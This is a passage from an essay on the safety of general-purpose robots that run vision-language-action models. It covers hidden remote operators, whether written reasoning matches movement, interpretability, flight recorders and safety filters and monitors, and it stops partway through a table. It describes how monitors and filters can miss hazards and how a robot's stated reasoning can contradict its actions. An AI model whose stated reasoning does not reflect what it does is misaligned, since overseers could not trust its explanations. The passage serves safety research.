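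Updates can also remove dangers. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, a page of investor research, describes how Figure uses logs of missed grasps and awkward placements at a BMW plant to update its models, and can then send the updates to its whole fleet. If Figure froze the software, the test results would stay valid, but every robot would keep its known faults. Retesting before each release seems better, though a maker that releases a model every three months would have to retest that often too.

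### When a person takes over

Remote operators let a company sell a robot before its software can do the work. 1X offers NEO this way, for sale or for $499 a month, and Mielnik (2026) notes in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that having operators steer the robot raises doubts about customers' privacy. 钟 (2026) explains in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that the business model has AI handle some tasks and people connect remotely for the rest, while the company collects data from homes and improves the software. Vargas (2026) finds NEO's new hands impressive in *Home robots can already walk* but says they still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores.

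An operator may well be safer than immature software, but problems arise when customers can't see which is in control. Suppose the software completes 70 of 100 chores and operators step in to complete another 25, so the family sees a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. If the company later asks each operator to watch twice as many robots, that rate could fall towards 70% with no change in the software. After an accident, nobody could tell from the robot's behaviour alone whether to examine the network or interview the operator.

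Sharing control between the robot and a person is the easiest of these design choices to make transparent. Without making the robot less capable, a coloured light could show when a person is in control, and the robot could record the time of each handover.

Labelling videos to show when a person is steering the robot would take even less effort. According to a *Wired* interview cited by 钟, engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration of its hands. Token Runner checked ten makers' videos in October 2026 and found none with a label showing when a person was steering. 1X's launch post for NEO had more than 69 million impressions and no such label in its text. Unitree labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous", so labelling is feasible.

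### What commerce explains

Engineering reasons are enough to explain why makers use end-to-end networks and pretrained backbones, which help robots do more, but not why they publish unlabelled videos or leave out failure counts.

Investors may be part of the explanation. Figure has raised about $1.9 billion, and its valuation rose fifteenfold in 18 months, according to Sacra's profile. Because so much depends on what humanoids might eventually do, a video of a robot filling a dishwasher is more useful to the company than a list of the robot's falls. This evidence is only circumstantial, since nobody knows how investors would have reacted to such a list.

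Suppliers also sell these models on their generality. Google DeepMind advertises *Gemini Robotics* as "The intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". A cobot assessment starts from the tool, the load and the room, which a supplier with that ambition can't know in advance. A short, closed list of tasks would be much easier to check, but it would remove the main reason to buy the model. Commercial pressure therefore helps explain why makers use pretrained backbones and learning after sale, since these are how they achieve generality.

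Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of information about how the networks work. Physical Intelligence has published its model's size, prompts and training methods, and even Figure gives its controllers' speeds and hours of training data. Secrecy probably matters more for records of failure. Sacra calls the stream of failure cases the "real moat" in humanoids, meaning the advantage competitors find hardest to copy. If that is right, companies have the most reason to guard the records that safety assessors most need. Giving assessors confidential access would ease this conflict, but the public would still have to trust the assessors' findings.

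### Is this an ordinary delay?

Perhaps none of this is unusual, and general-purpose robots are at the stage collaborative arms were at before ISO/TS 15066 was published in 2016.

The comparison fits some of the choices well, such as handover lights, version records and labelled failures. These require no scientific discovery, so makers could adopt them as the industry matures or as customers demand them. Some designs are already becoming easier to inspect. For example, π0.7 adds pictures of the intended result to the written steps of π0.5, so an engineer has more to check when a step goes wrong.

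Safety limits are harder to set for a robot's neural networks than for the force and pressure a collaborative robot (cobot) applies. Before 2016, cobot makers lacked agreed limits on force and pressure, but engineers already knew how to measure both. Puljiz and Hein (2022), in *Updating Industrial Robots for Emerging Technologies*, compared four industrial arms and found that the three collaborative ones had built-in sensors that can detect a collision and limit its force. Once a committee agrees on a limit, an engineer can set such an arm to stay within it. But when an end-to-end robot holds a wet glass too loosely, someone must be able to identify and measure the cause before a committee can set a limit on it.

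Cobot designs also stayed stable long enough for standards committees to catch up. Puljiz and Hein write that the design of industrial arms has barely changed in more than 65 years, with collaborative robots as the only exception. Learned policies change within months, and the changes don't always make them easier to inspect, as Figure's replacement of its balance code illustrates. The explanation that checking methods are only lagging behind would be much stronger if makers kept one architecture for several years and engineers got steadily better at tracing its failures.

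## What can people find out about why a robot acts as it does?

A person standing beside a robot may have a second to work out what it is about to do, while an engineer tracing a fault can spend weeks on one movement and examine the inner workings of the neural network that produced it.

### Movement that reveals the goal

Roboticists can measure legibility, or how early a movement gives away its goal, as the probability that an onlooker assigns to the true goal while the movement unfolds. They assume that the onlooker expects efficient routes, so a goal becomes less likely if the movement so far would be a detour on the way there. In a simple version, each centimetre of detour halves a goal's weight:

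P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × 2⁻ᵈ

Here *d* is the detour in centimetres. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early moments.

Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand 20 cm apart, 60 cm ahead of the gripper, and the robot is going to pick up the blue one. If the gripper heads straight for the blue cup, after 15 cm of forward travel it is only 1.1 cm closer to that cup than to the red one, and the onlooker thinks there is a 68% chance that the robot is reaching for blue. If the gripper first swings sideways until it is directly in line with the blue cup, it is 4.2 cm closer to blue after the same forward travel, and the probability is 95%. The swing lengthens the path by about 2 cm and makes the motion slightly less predictable, because someone who already knew the goal would expect the straight route.

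Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the large models that now control robots can learn to move this way, since developers mostly train them to complete tasks. Whatever the training method, the calculation also requires a list of possible goals, and for a general-purpose robot in a kitchen that list is long. A robot reaching for a knife may be about to slice bread, clear the table or hand the knife to someone, and all three begin with the same reach.

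### Lights and displayed plans

A light can convey information that movement can't, such as why the robot has stopped. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) mounted an electric carving knife on a robot arm. They added coloured lights because sound may be impractical in a noisy plant. Green means normal operation. Yellow means that an overhead camera has detected a hand nearby. Red can mean that a hand is in the robot's working area, that the knife has hit something hard, or that the last cut may have failed. The robot judges the cut by how far the meat moved, with an uncertainty of 12% for a shift of 1.1 cm and 93% for 4.5 cm.

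A screen also shows the planned cut as a line over a photograph of the meat. The robot waits until the worker approves the line, and the worker can drag points on it to change the cut.

Twenty experts, half from meat processing and half from robotics, watched four demonstrations. Two compared a manual emergency stop with the automatic one, and two compared a robot that cut without notice with one that showed its plan. The experts rated the versions with the new features higher on safety, usefulness and how little monitoring the robot needed, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop. But when they ranked the robot that showed its plan against the one that didn't, the average ranks were similar. They considered the lights and the screen useful but less important than the automatic stop.

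A light can only show what the sensors detect. In a separate test without the knife, five people reached into the working area 50 times, and the camera system detected 47 of those entries (94%). In the other three cases, the light would presumably have stayed green while a hand was within the robot's reach.

A robot must also have a plan before it can display one. The meat-cutting software separates meat from fat by colour and computes the whole cut before the arm moves. A VLA like π0.7 generates about a second of movement at a time, so it has no complete path to display. It could show its written description of the step and its generated picture of the intended result, but a parent couldn't tell from either how close the arm will pass to the child.

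### Written reasoning and the movement that follows

Some VLAs write out longer reasoning before the robot moves, describing what its cameras show and what it should do next. If this text determined the movement, an engineer could find mistakes by reading it and fix them by editing it.

This may fail because a model like π0.5 bases its movements on the camera images as well as the text, and it doesn't have to use the text. If the images alone are enough to predict what the demonstrator did, training does little to make the network rely on the text.

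In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car changes lanes, and its reasoning mentions a fallen tree in the road. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, a researcher can remove the tree from the image and see whether the car still changes lanes. The team also compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that extra training often improved the driving even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

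For robot arms, the most detailed measurements come from Karnik, Lee and colleagues' *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026). They tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten steps of movement, on simulated tabletop tasks. About 81% of its reasoning texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten steps that followed, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not move noticeably in 76.1%.

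Many of the cases in which the gripper didn't move may be harmless, since the text can mention a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object. The contradictions are harder to dismiss as harmless, because when the text called for releasing an object, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to correct DeepThinkVLA's reasoning as it was generated. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success did not improve (78.9% before, 78.3% after). In a further test of 100 episodes per condition, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish instead and 91% with no reasoning at all. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

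An experiment on the same model seems to contradict this. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, gave DeepThinkVLA wrong instructions, and its success on the intended tasks fell to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instructions but supplied the reasoning the model writes for the correct ones, success rose to 59.3%.

The most likely explanation is that the written reasoning affects the robot's actions when nothing else identifies the task. In Karnik and colleagues' tests the robot already had a correct instruction, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' experiment the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. An engineer can therefore sometimes redirect this robot by editing its reasoning, but can't use the reasoning to predict when the gripper will open.

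Other models may behave differently. When Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction method to a driving model, the share of 300 difficult simulated scenes with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. A maker who offers written reasoning as a safety feature would have to measure the link between that reasoning and the actions of its own robot.

A robot's written plan can also be right while its movement is wrong. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. The paper's method generates several candidate movements, simulates the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model pick the one that best matches the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine learned skills. The method depends on predicting what each movement will do, which is much easier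 in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research examines the network's internal activity without relying on what the model writes about itself. At each layer of π0.5, this activity is lists of one or two thousand numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "features", in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

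In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026), Swann, McGranahan and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 and to OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and matched 95 (79%) to a recognisable event or scene.

That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a feature counts as interpretable even if it responds only to one memorised scene. Swann and colleagues used a classifier to sort all the features into general and memorised ones. It labelled 97% of π0.5's features as memorised when the model was trained on a small set of simulated tasks, and 89% when it was trained on a larger, more varied set of real recordings. The classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset, so the comparison between datasets is more informative than either percentage.

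The general features affect behaviour. One becomes active when the gripper lines up above an object. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it in simulation, the robot hovered over the object instead of picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying things made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed a basket out of the way.

Other researchers look for a quantity they have chosen in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, for instance, identified internal directions linked to speed and direction of movement. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average a layer's activity into one list *x* and estimate the quantity as a weighted sum, *r* = *w*·*x* + *b*. If the estimate *r* exceeds a limit *L*, they add the smallest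 change to *x* that brings it back:

*u* = (*L* − *r*) *w* / |*w*|²

The method helped π0.5 keep to the chosen limits better, in simulation and on a real arm, and added about 1% to computing time. However, the formula guarantees only that the estimate meets the limit. If the estimate is wrong, the arm may still exceed the limit, so the method cannot replace a speed limit in the robot's safety controller.

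Experiments on a robot's inputs and internal activity can also reveal that it only appears to follow instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested a version of OpenVLA that completed 99.2% of one group of simulated tasks when given instructions. It still completed 96% when the instruction was blank, because the scene alone was enough to determine each task.

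In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and copied it into the network during a different task. The robot repeated the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though its cameras showed a different scene. They conclude that the network stores movements as positions in space, without reference to the objects in view. The result is weaker evidence for this than the percentage suggests, because they overwrote the last two layers of the part that generates movements. The movement is nearly complete at that point, so the old path was bound to reappear to some extent. The same kind of intervention overrode the robot's behavior only 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA, a smaller model with a different structure.

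An engineer could use these tools to investigate the wet tumbler from the previous section. The engineer could show the network pictures of wet and dry glasses and check whether a weighted sum of its activity distinguishes them. If it does, the activity contains information about the water, and altering that activity would test whether this information affects the grip. But the engineer has to suspect the water first, and a failed search would not prove that the information is missing, since the network might encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

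### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford called the device an "ethical black box" and proposed that it continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states.

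For a robot controlled by a VLA, the recorder would need to save all the network's inputs and outputs with their times, the exact version of the model, and who was in control. π0.7 starts each chunk of movement from random numbers, which are easy to overlook but would also need to be saved. Without them, an investigator can establish only how often the robot would have moved as it did. An investigator who has the numbers and the old model can reproduce the movement almost exactly, so the maker has to keep every version it has released.

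If the arm hits the child, an investigator can learn from the record whether the child was in the camera images, which step was active and whether a remote operator was steering. As with the water on the glass, the investigator can also edit the child out of the last images and rerun the network to see whether the movement changes.

This kind of replay works for only one chunk at a time. Once the edited images change the arm's movement, the camera recording no longer matches where the arm would have been, so the investigator needs a simulation to go further. The investigator also can't get a reason in words from the record, because the network may never have computed anything that corresponds to one.

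A recorder like this would also film a family at home all day. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) warns that full transparency can compromise privacy. Aircraft recorders overwrite old data, and a home robot could do the same unless it detects a collision. But it would then lose the record of any injury it failed to notice. European law requires machinery logs to include little of this material.

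### Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001

Winfield's article also described a planned standard with measurable levels of transparency for different groups. The engineering association IEEE has since published it as IEEE 7001-2021. The groups are users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table applies the users' scale to the robot that clears the table in the flat.

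| Level | What users must get | What the family might get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with examples of behaviour | Examples for common chores, though the list can't be complete |
| 2 | Interactive training | Practice in a simulated kitchen |
| 3 | A brief answer to "Why did you just do that?" | "I was taking the knife to the sink" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if...?" | "If the child came in, I would stop" |
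| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A commentary that gives more detail when a parent wants it |

Any maker can achieve levels 1 and 2. For level 3, the robot could repeat its last written step, although DeepThinkVLA's results are a reason to check such answers against the recorded movement. Level 4 is riskier because the language model inside a VLA can produce fluent text saying that the robot will stop for the child, but nothing ensures that the policy's later movements will match. An assessor would have to stage the situation with a dummy and see what the robot does.

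The separate scales prevent a maker from hiding a weakness in an average score. If the robot answers questions well but saves no data, it could reach level 3 for users while leaving an investigator with almost no evidence. A visiting grandparent is a bystander and has different needs from the parents, such as knowing that the robot moves by itself and records video. A certification body needs technical details and verified test results, which a conversation with the robot can't replace.

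### Trust without safety

Explanations may persuade people to trust a robot more than they should. Farooq and Iqbal, who favour transparency, concede that simplified explanations can create misplaced confidence. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who answered questions using advice from AI software. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

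People can trust robots too much even without an explanation. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 people through a building before a staged fire alarm. All 26 followed it during the apparent emergency, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The meat-cutting study may show the same problem. The experts rated the robot that displayed its plan as safer than the one that didn't, although displaying a plan on a screen does not keep a person's hand away from the knife. The statistical test covered all four demonstrations together, so it does not establish that this particular difference was real.

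Transparency has uses besides predicting what a robot will do. Farooq and Iqbal argue that people need to trace a system's decisions in order to assign responsibility and correct errors. If a robot injures a child and its recorder shows that a camera never captured the child, the maker can move the camera on every robot it has sold, even though nobody can use the record to predict the next accident. People can also use the record to settle whether the maker, a remote operator or the parents should be held responsible for the injury.

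This is a good defence of recorders and tools for engineers, which are useful whether or not they make anybody in the flat feel safe. It is a weaker defence of explanations for users, who have to decide in the moment whether to step in. Ratings of trust or perceived safety are the wrong way to judge such explanations. A better experiment would have a robot make deliberate mistakes in front of people, with and without an explanation, and count how often they stop it in time.

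## Can a separate safety layer contain a policy that cannot be verified?

A person beside the robot may not react in time, and engineers cannot yet prove what a large network will do next. A safety layer avoids both problems by treating the policy as a black box. The policy outputs a movement command, and a simpler program between the policy and the motors passes it on, changes it or stops the robot. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler program. If they succeed, a stated condition, such as a minimum distance from people, holds even when the policy outputs an unsafe command.

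A laser scanner wired to the brakes is the most basic safety layer because it can only stop the robot. Researchers have since developed layers that interrupt the robot's work less.

### Switching to a backup controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. It pairs a capable but not fully verified controller with a simple, verified backup, and switches between them according to a rule. In the flat from the earlier examples, the VLA would be the unverified controller, and the backup might just brake the arms and the wheels.

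The rule has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a standard way to do this. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids every failure and brings the robot to a condition in which it can safely remain. The rule accepts the policy's next movement only if it leaves the robot in a recoverable state. Otherwise the backup takes over and keeps the robot within the recoverable states. A robot that starts in a recoverable state will therefore always be in one, whatever the policy proposes.

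Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop. If the rule runs ten times a second, the robot covers 0.1 m between checks, so the backup must take over once the wall is less than 0.35 m away. But a heavy load might halve the braking to 1 m/s², in which case the robot would need 0.5 m to stop and the same rule would let it hit the wall. The proof therefore depends on accurately predicting what each movement does. It also requires a safe backup, which is a problem for a two-legged robot that falls over when it stops.

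In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a small working system of this kind for inspecting nuclear sites. Standard, unverified navigation software drives a four-wheeled robot. A separate safety program, whose decision logic is a single rule, stops the robot when its lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The team used a model checker, which explores every possible execution of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. They also modelled the component that forwards driving commands and proved that, in the model, a stop request replaces any command with zero speed.

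In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the team moved cones and barrels into its path. In simulation, the safety program had to step in repeatedly even after the team had adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes.

The proof does not guarantee that the robot stops in time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times. The rule registers the robot as stopped as soon as it has sent the command, so the proved statement would remain true even if the brakes failed. The proof also assumes the 5 cm distance without testing it. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.45 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can stop in a dangerous place. They also acknowledge that the navigation software and the safety program shared a lidar and a computer, and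 that a final version should separate them.

Engineers can also have software generate the safety controller. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes how this was done for a welding cell at a British company. The researchers described the cell's activities, its hazards and the possible responses, and a tool searched for the best combination. If the operator comes close to the welding spot, for example, the controller can switch off the welder, stop the arm and tell the operator to leave. The controller can resume work afterwards.

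In Gleirscher and Calinescu's largest model, with seven critical events, a controller chosen for low effort and little nuisance always got from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. When the controller was chosen for productivity instead, the average probability of doing so fell to 72%. These figures describe only the model, because the controller had not yet been run on a robot. Gleirscher and Calinescu also had to guess the model's probabilities, such as a 5% chance that the range finder misses the operator. Their method starts from a complete list of activities, which a general-purpose robot doesn't have.

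### Changing a command as little as possible

A sudden switch to the brakes interrupts the task. A safety filter can instead trim each command just enough to keep the robot safe. The usual mathematical tool is the control barrier function, for which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is a standard reference. The designer defines a safety margin *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The margin may shrink, but no faster than a chosen multiple *α* of its current size:

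d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

*Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) gives the usual form of the filter. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the original controller's command.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and *α* is 1 per second. At distance *d*, the margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed *v* and the person approaches at speed *w*, the margin shrinks at *v* + *w*, so the condition becomes:

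*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5) − *w*

| Distance | Person's approach speed | Robot's speed limit towards the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.2 m/s (the robot must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster) |

If the policy outputs a speed of 0.2 m/s toward someone standing still 0.8 m away, the filter does not change it. If the policy outputs 0.6 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.3 m/s. A robot that starts 1.5 m away and always moves at the limit is 0.87 m away after one second and 0.55 m away after three, and it never reaches 0.5 m. Doubling *α* would let the robot start at 2 m/s, but it would have to brake four times as hard.

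The condition is useful only if the robot can always satisfy it. If the person in the last row walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot must retreat at 1.3 m/s, which it can't do if a kitchen counter is right behind it. The designer must therefore prove that every safe state has a permitted command within the motors' limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a case in which even unlimited motor power doesn't help, because the command has no immediate effect on the margin. The example also assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed at once. If commands set forces instead of speeds, engineers need a more complicated version of the condition.

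A filter can also leave the robot stuck. If the robot is reaching for a cup directly behind someone who is standing still, the smallest safe change to its command is to remove the forward motion. The robot slows to a stop half a metre from the person and stays there, even if there is a way round. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted stopping points and endless loops. These are failures of reliability, but owners may be tempted to switch off a filter that keeps causing them.

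This mathematics does not depend on how the policy works. *ShieldNN* (2020), for instance, adds a provably safe filter to an unsafe neural controller. The filter replaces any command outside the allowed set with one inside it.

### Filters built on learned world models

Distance is easy to write as a formula, but there is no good formula for when a robot is about to spill hot milk. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore builds a filter on a world model, which predicts future camera images. From these images, the filter estimates how close the robot is to a state in which failure is inevitable. A second learned component supplies movements that lead away from that state. The filter doesn't depend on a particular policy. *AnySafe* (2025) adds a way to change the forbidden condition during use by giving the filter an image of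 what to avoid.

Such a filter covers more hazards than a distance rule, but its predictions are learned, so there is no comparable proof. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes an experiment in which the training data contained no examples of the robot entering a forbidden region. When the world model had to predict a path into that region, it predicted that the robot would jump from there to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction could approve the dangerous path.

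A safety filter can also make the opposite error and block safe movements. A world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and may drop details that matter for safety. If the lists for a folded napkin and a child's hand are nearly the same, a filter that always stops the robot from grabbing the hand will also stop it from picking up the napkin.

Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping recorded movements that look alike to the filter. The "overlap" is the share of safe movements grouped with at least one unsafe movement. If 300 of 1,000 safe movements are in such groups, the overlap is 30%. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share of the safe movements to refuse all the unsafe ones.

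They then compared three designs on a simulated navigation task. The first trained a safety classifier on top of an existing world model, the second trained the world model itself with safety labels, and the third added a separate network trained only on the safety labels. The separate network had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe movements and let the robot reach the most goals. This is some evidence that independence can improve performance as well as safety. But the separate network received the same observations as the world model, so it can't recover anything the sensors missed.

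### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A failure detector raises an alarm rather than changing the robot's movements itself, so that the robot can stop, go back a step or call a person. Many earlier detectors handled only one task each or treated anything unfamiliar as a failure, so they would be useless on a robot that gets new tasks every day. *SAFE* (2025) presents a VLA failure detector that works across tasks.

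The detector is a network of only one or two layers. It reads the VLA's internal activity just before the VLA turns it into movement, and outputs a score for how likely the task is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts, after noticing that activity during failures looked similar across tasks. They tested it on tasks left out of training, such as three of the ten in one simulated set.

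On these unseen tasks, the best version of the detector scored 78.0, averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best rival method scored 73.9. A score of 78 means that, given one failed attempt and one successful one, the detector gives the failed attempt the higher failure score about 78% of the time. The same version scored 81.4 on familiar tasks, so its score dropped by only 3.4 points on new ones.

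That may be good enough to decide when to call an operator, but it is far too weak for a safety function. The detector also predicts failed tasks, not injuries, and it is not independent of the policy. If the VLA fails to detect the child, its internal activity may contain nothing for the detector to find.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A filter that scores danger needs a threshold for refusing movements, and conformal prediction can set one with a known error rate. Suppose engineers have recorded the filter's scores for 99 unsafe movements. They use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, and the filter refuses any movement that reaches it. If the next unsafe movement comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that the filter allows it is at most 5%.

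The method works even if the score is poor, but the filter then refuses more safe movements. Guaranteeing a low error rate requires a lot of data. With *n* recorded unsafe movements, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so a rate of 5% requires at least 19 unsafe movements and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask its user a question. Suppose a parent says "put the cup away", and the robot's planner gives the dishwasher a confidence of 0.55, the cupboard 0.35 and the bin 0.10. In earlier trials, engineers found that the right option scored above 0.2 in 90% of cases. Two options score above 0.2, so the robot asks which one the parent means. If only one had, the robot would have put the cup there without asking.

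The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. A change of task breaks this assumption. If engineers set the threshold with cups and plates, the 5% bound does not apply to hot milk. A new version of the policy can also break it, because the robot will propose different movements.

Even when the condition holds, the bound limits only the average miss rate. If one hazard in 20 involves a knife, a filter that misses 43% of knife hazards and 3% of the others still meets a 5% bound.

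The bounds also differ in which error they limit. Mootz and colleagues calibrate on unsafe movements, so their bound limits the share of hazards that the filter misses. *SAFE* calibrates on successful attempts, so its bound limits false alarms. With a setting of 10%, at most 10% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm, but the detector could still miss most failures. The calibration also uses familiar tasks, so even the limit on false alarms doesn't carry over to new tasks, where a general-purpose robot most needs help.

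### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model can describe almost any scene, so it seems a natural monitor for a robot whose tasks are not fixed in advance. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. Three openly available models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) classified each of 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The frames came from 25 recordings of mobile robots driving indoors and through crowds. The team varied how many earlier frames each model received, from one to 31, and whether it also received data on motion and distance, making 96 configurations across the three models.

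The models almost never recognised danger that was already present. No configuration identified more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The highest accuracy was 73.4%, only slightly above the 71.6% that a program would have scored by answering "safe" every time.

They appeared to do better at giving early warnings. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and two of the InternVL configurations gave a warning before 84 of them. But a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to leave time to react and brake, and late enough that people can tell what it refers to. Even when Farooq and colleagues accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than necessary, the best configuration gave a well-timed warning for only 19 events, and most warnings came too early.

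The high count of 84 is probably due in large part to frequent alarms. One of those two configurations was right about only 54% of the frames. Even if it got every dangerous or potentially dangerous frame wrong, it must also have raised an alarm on at least 24% of the safe ones. In many configurations, InternVL was also more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, which would undermine any rule for requesting help when confidence is low.

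The test is somewhat unfair to these models. The team derived the correct labels mainly from measured distances and did not tell the models the thresholds, so a lidar and one line of code would have matched the labels almost perfectly. A vision-language model would be more valuable for hazards that a lidar can't detect, which the study didn't include. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and had no training for the task. Larger ones would probably be more accurate, but they may be too slow to answer before the robot needs to brake.

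### The dispute over separate layers

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) argues for separate safety layers. It proposes two gates that the policy can't bypass. A decision gate checks the plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks every command to the motors. Neither gate should share parameters or training objectives with the policy.

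The main argument for a separate safety layer is that its independence makes it possible to verify and update. Engineers can audit a small component and add a new rule without retraining the robot. A proof that doesn't depend on the policy also remains valid when the maker replaces the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model, which seems even more useful.

The two gates can also work together. In a thought experiment from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor gives the action gate a distance to enforce, and the gate keeps the pan 1.0 m from the child, compared with 0.3 m for an ordinary object, while the robot puts it down somewhere further away. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. The paper reports no tests of the architecture.

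In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no single layer can be enough, because the relevant information arrives at different times. In their example, a care robot has to visit three residents. Checking the instruction can establish that the robot must not disturb anyone's rest, but only a look at the building reveals that one room is off limits, and only the moving robot can detect a resident stepping into the corridor. Improving one layer doesn't make up for a gap in another. If each of the three layers does its job 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related.

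Some of the best objections to safety layers appear in papers that favour them. One is that a layer that understands every task must be about as general as the policy. To stop the robot from giving a one-year-old a blueberry, the layer has to recognise the fruit, the child and the risk of choking. That takes another large model, which nobody can verify either. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same trade-off for conversational systems, where guardrails offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement with a narrow scope.

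Another objection is that the safety layer may fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and the layer misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if both rely on the same camera and similar training data, the layer might miss half of the policy's mistakes, and one would get through every 2,000 tasks. Kim and colleagues concede that even models from different companies may share training data and fail together. Separate sensors would help more than a second model that uses the same images.

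Several cautious layers can also stop the robot from moving at all. If three layers each independently refuse 10% of safe movements, only about 73% of safe movements are allowed. Bensalem and colleagues admit that their architecture could certify a layer that blocks everything. Kim and colleagues suggest that the decision gate should approve a plan whenever the action gate can keep it safe, but the action gate can only do this for dangers that someone has expressed as distances, speeds or forces.

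Supporters of a separate safety layer seem right about dangers that a sensor can measure directly. Critics have the better case on dangers that depend on recognising objects and people, because the layer then becomes a second unverified model. It may still catch some mistakes, but engineers would have to measure how many it catches, as they would have to measure the policy's own reliability.

### What a verified layer covers now

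The table applies this to the wheeled robot in the flat.

| Hazard | Coverage by a verified layer | What the layer needs |
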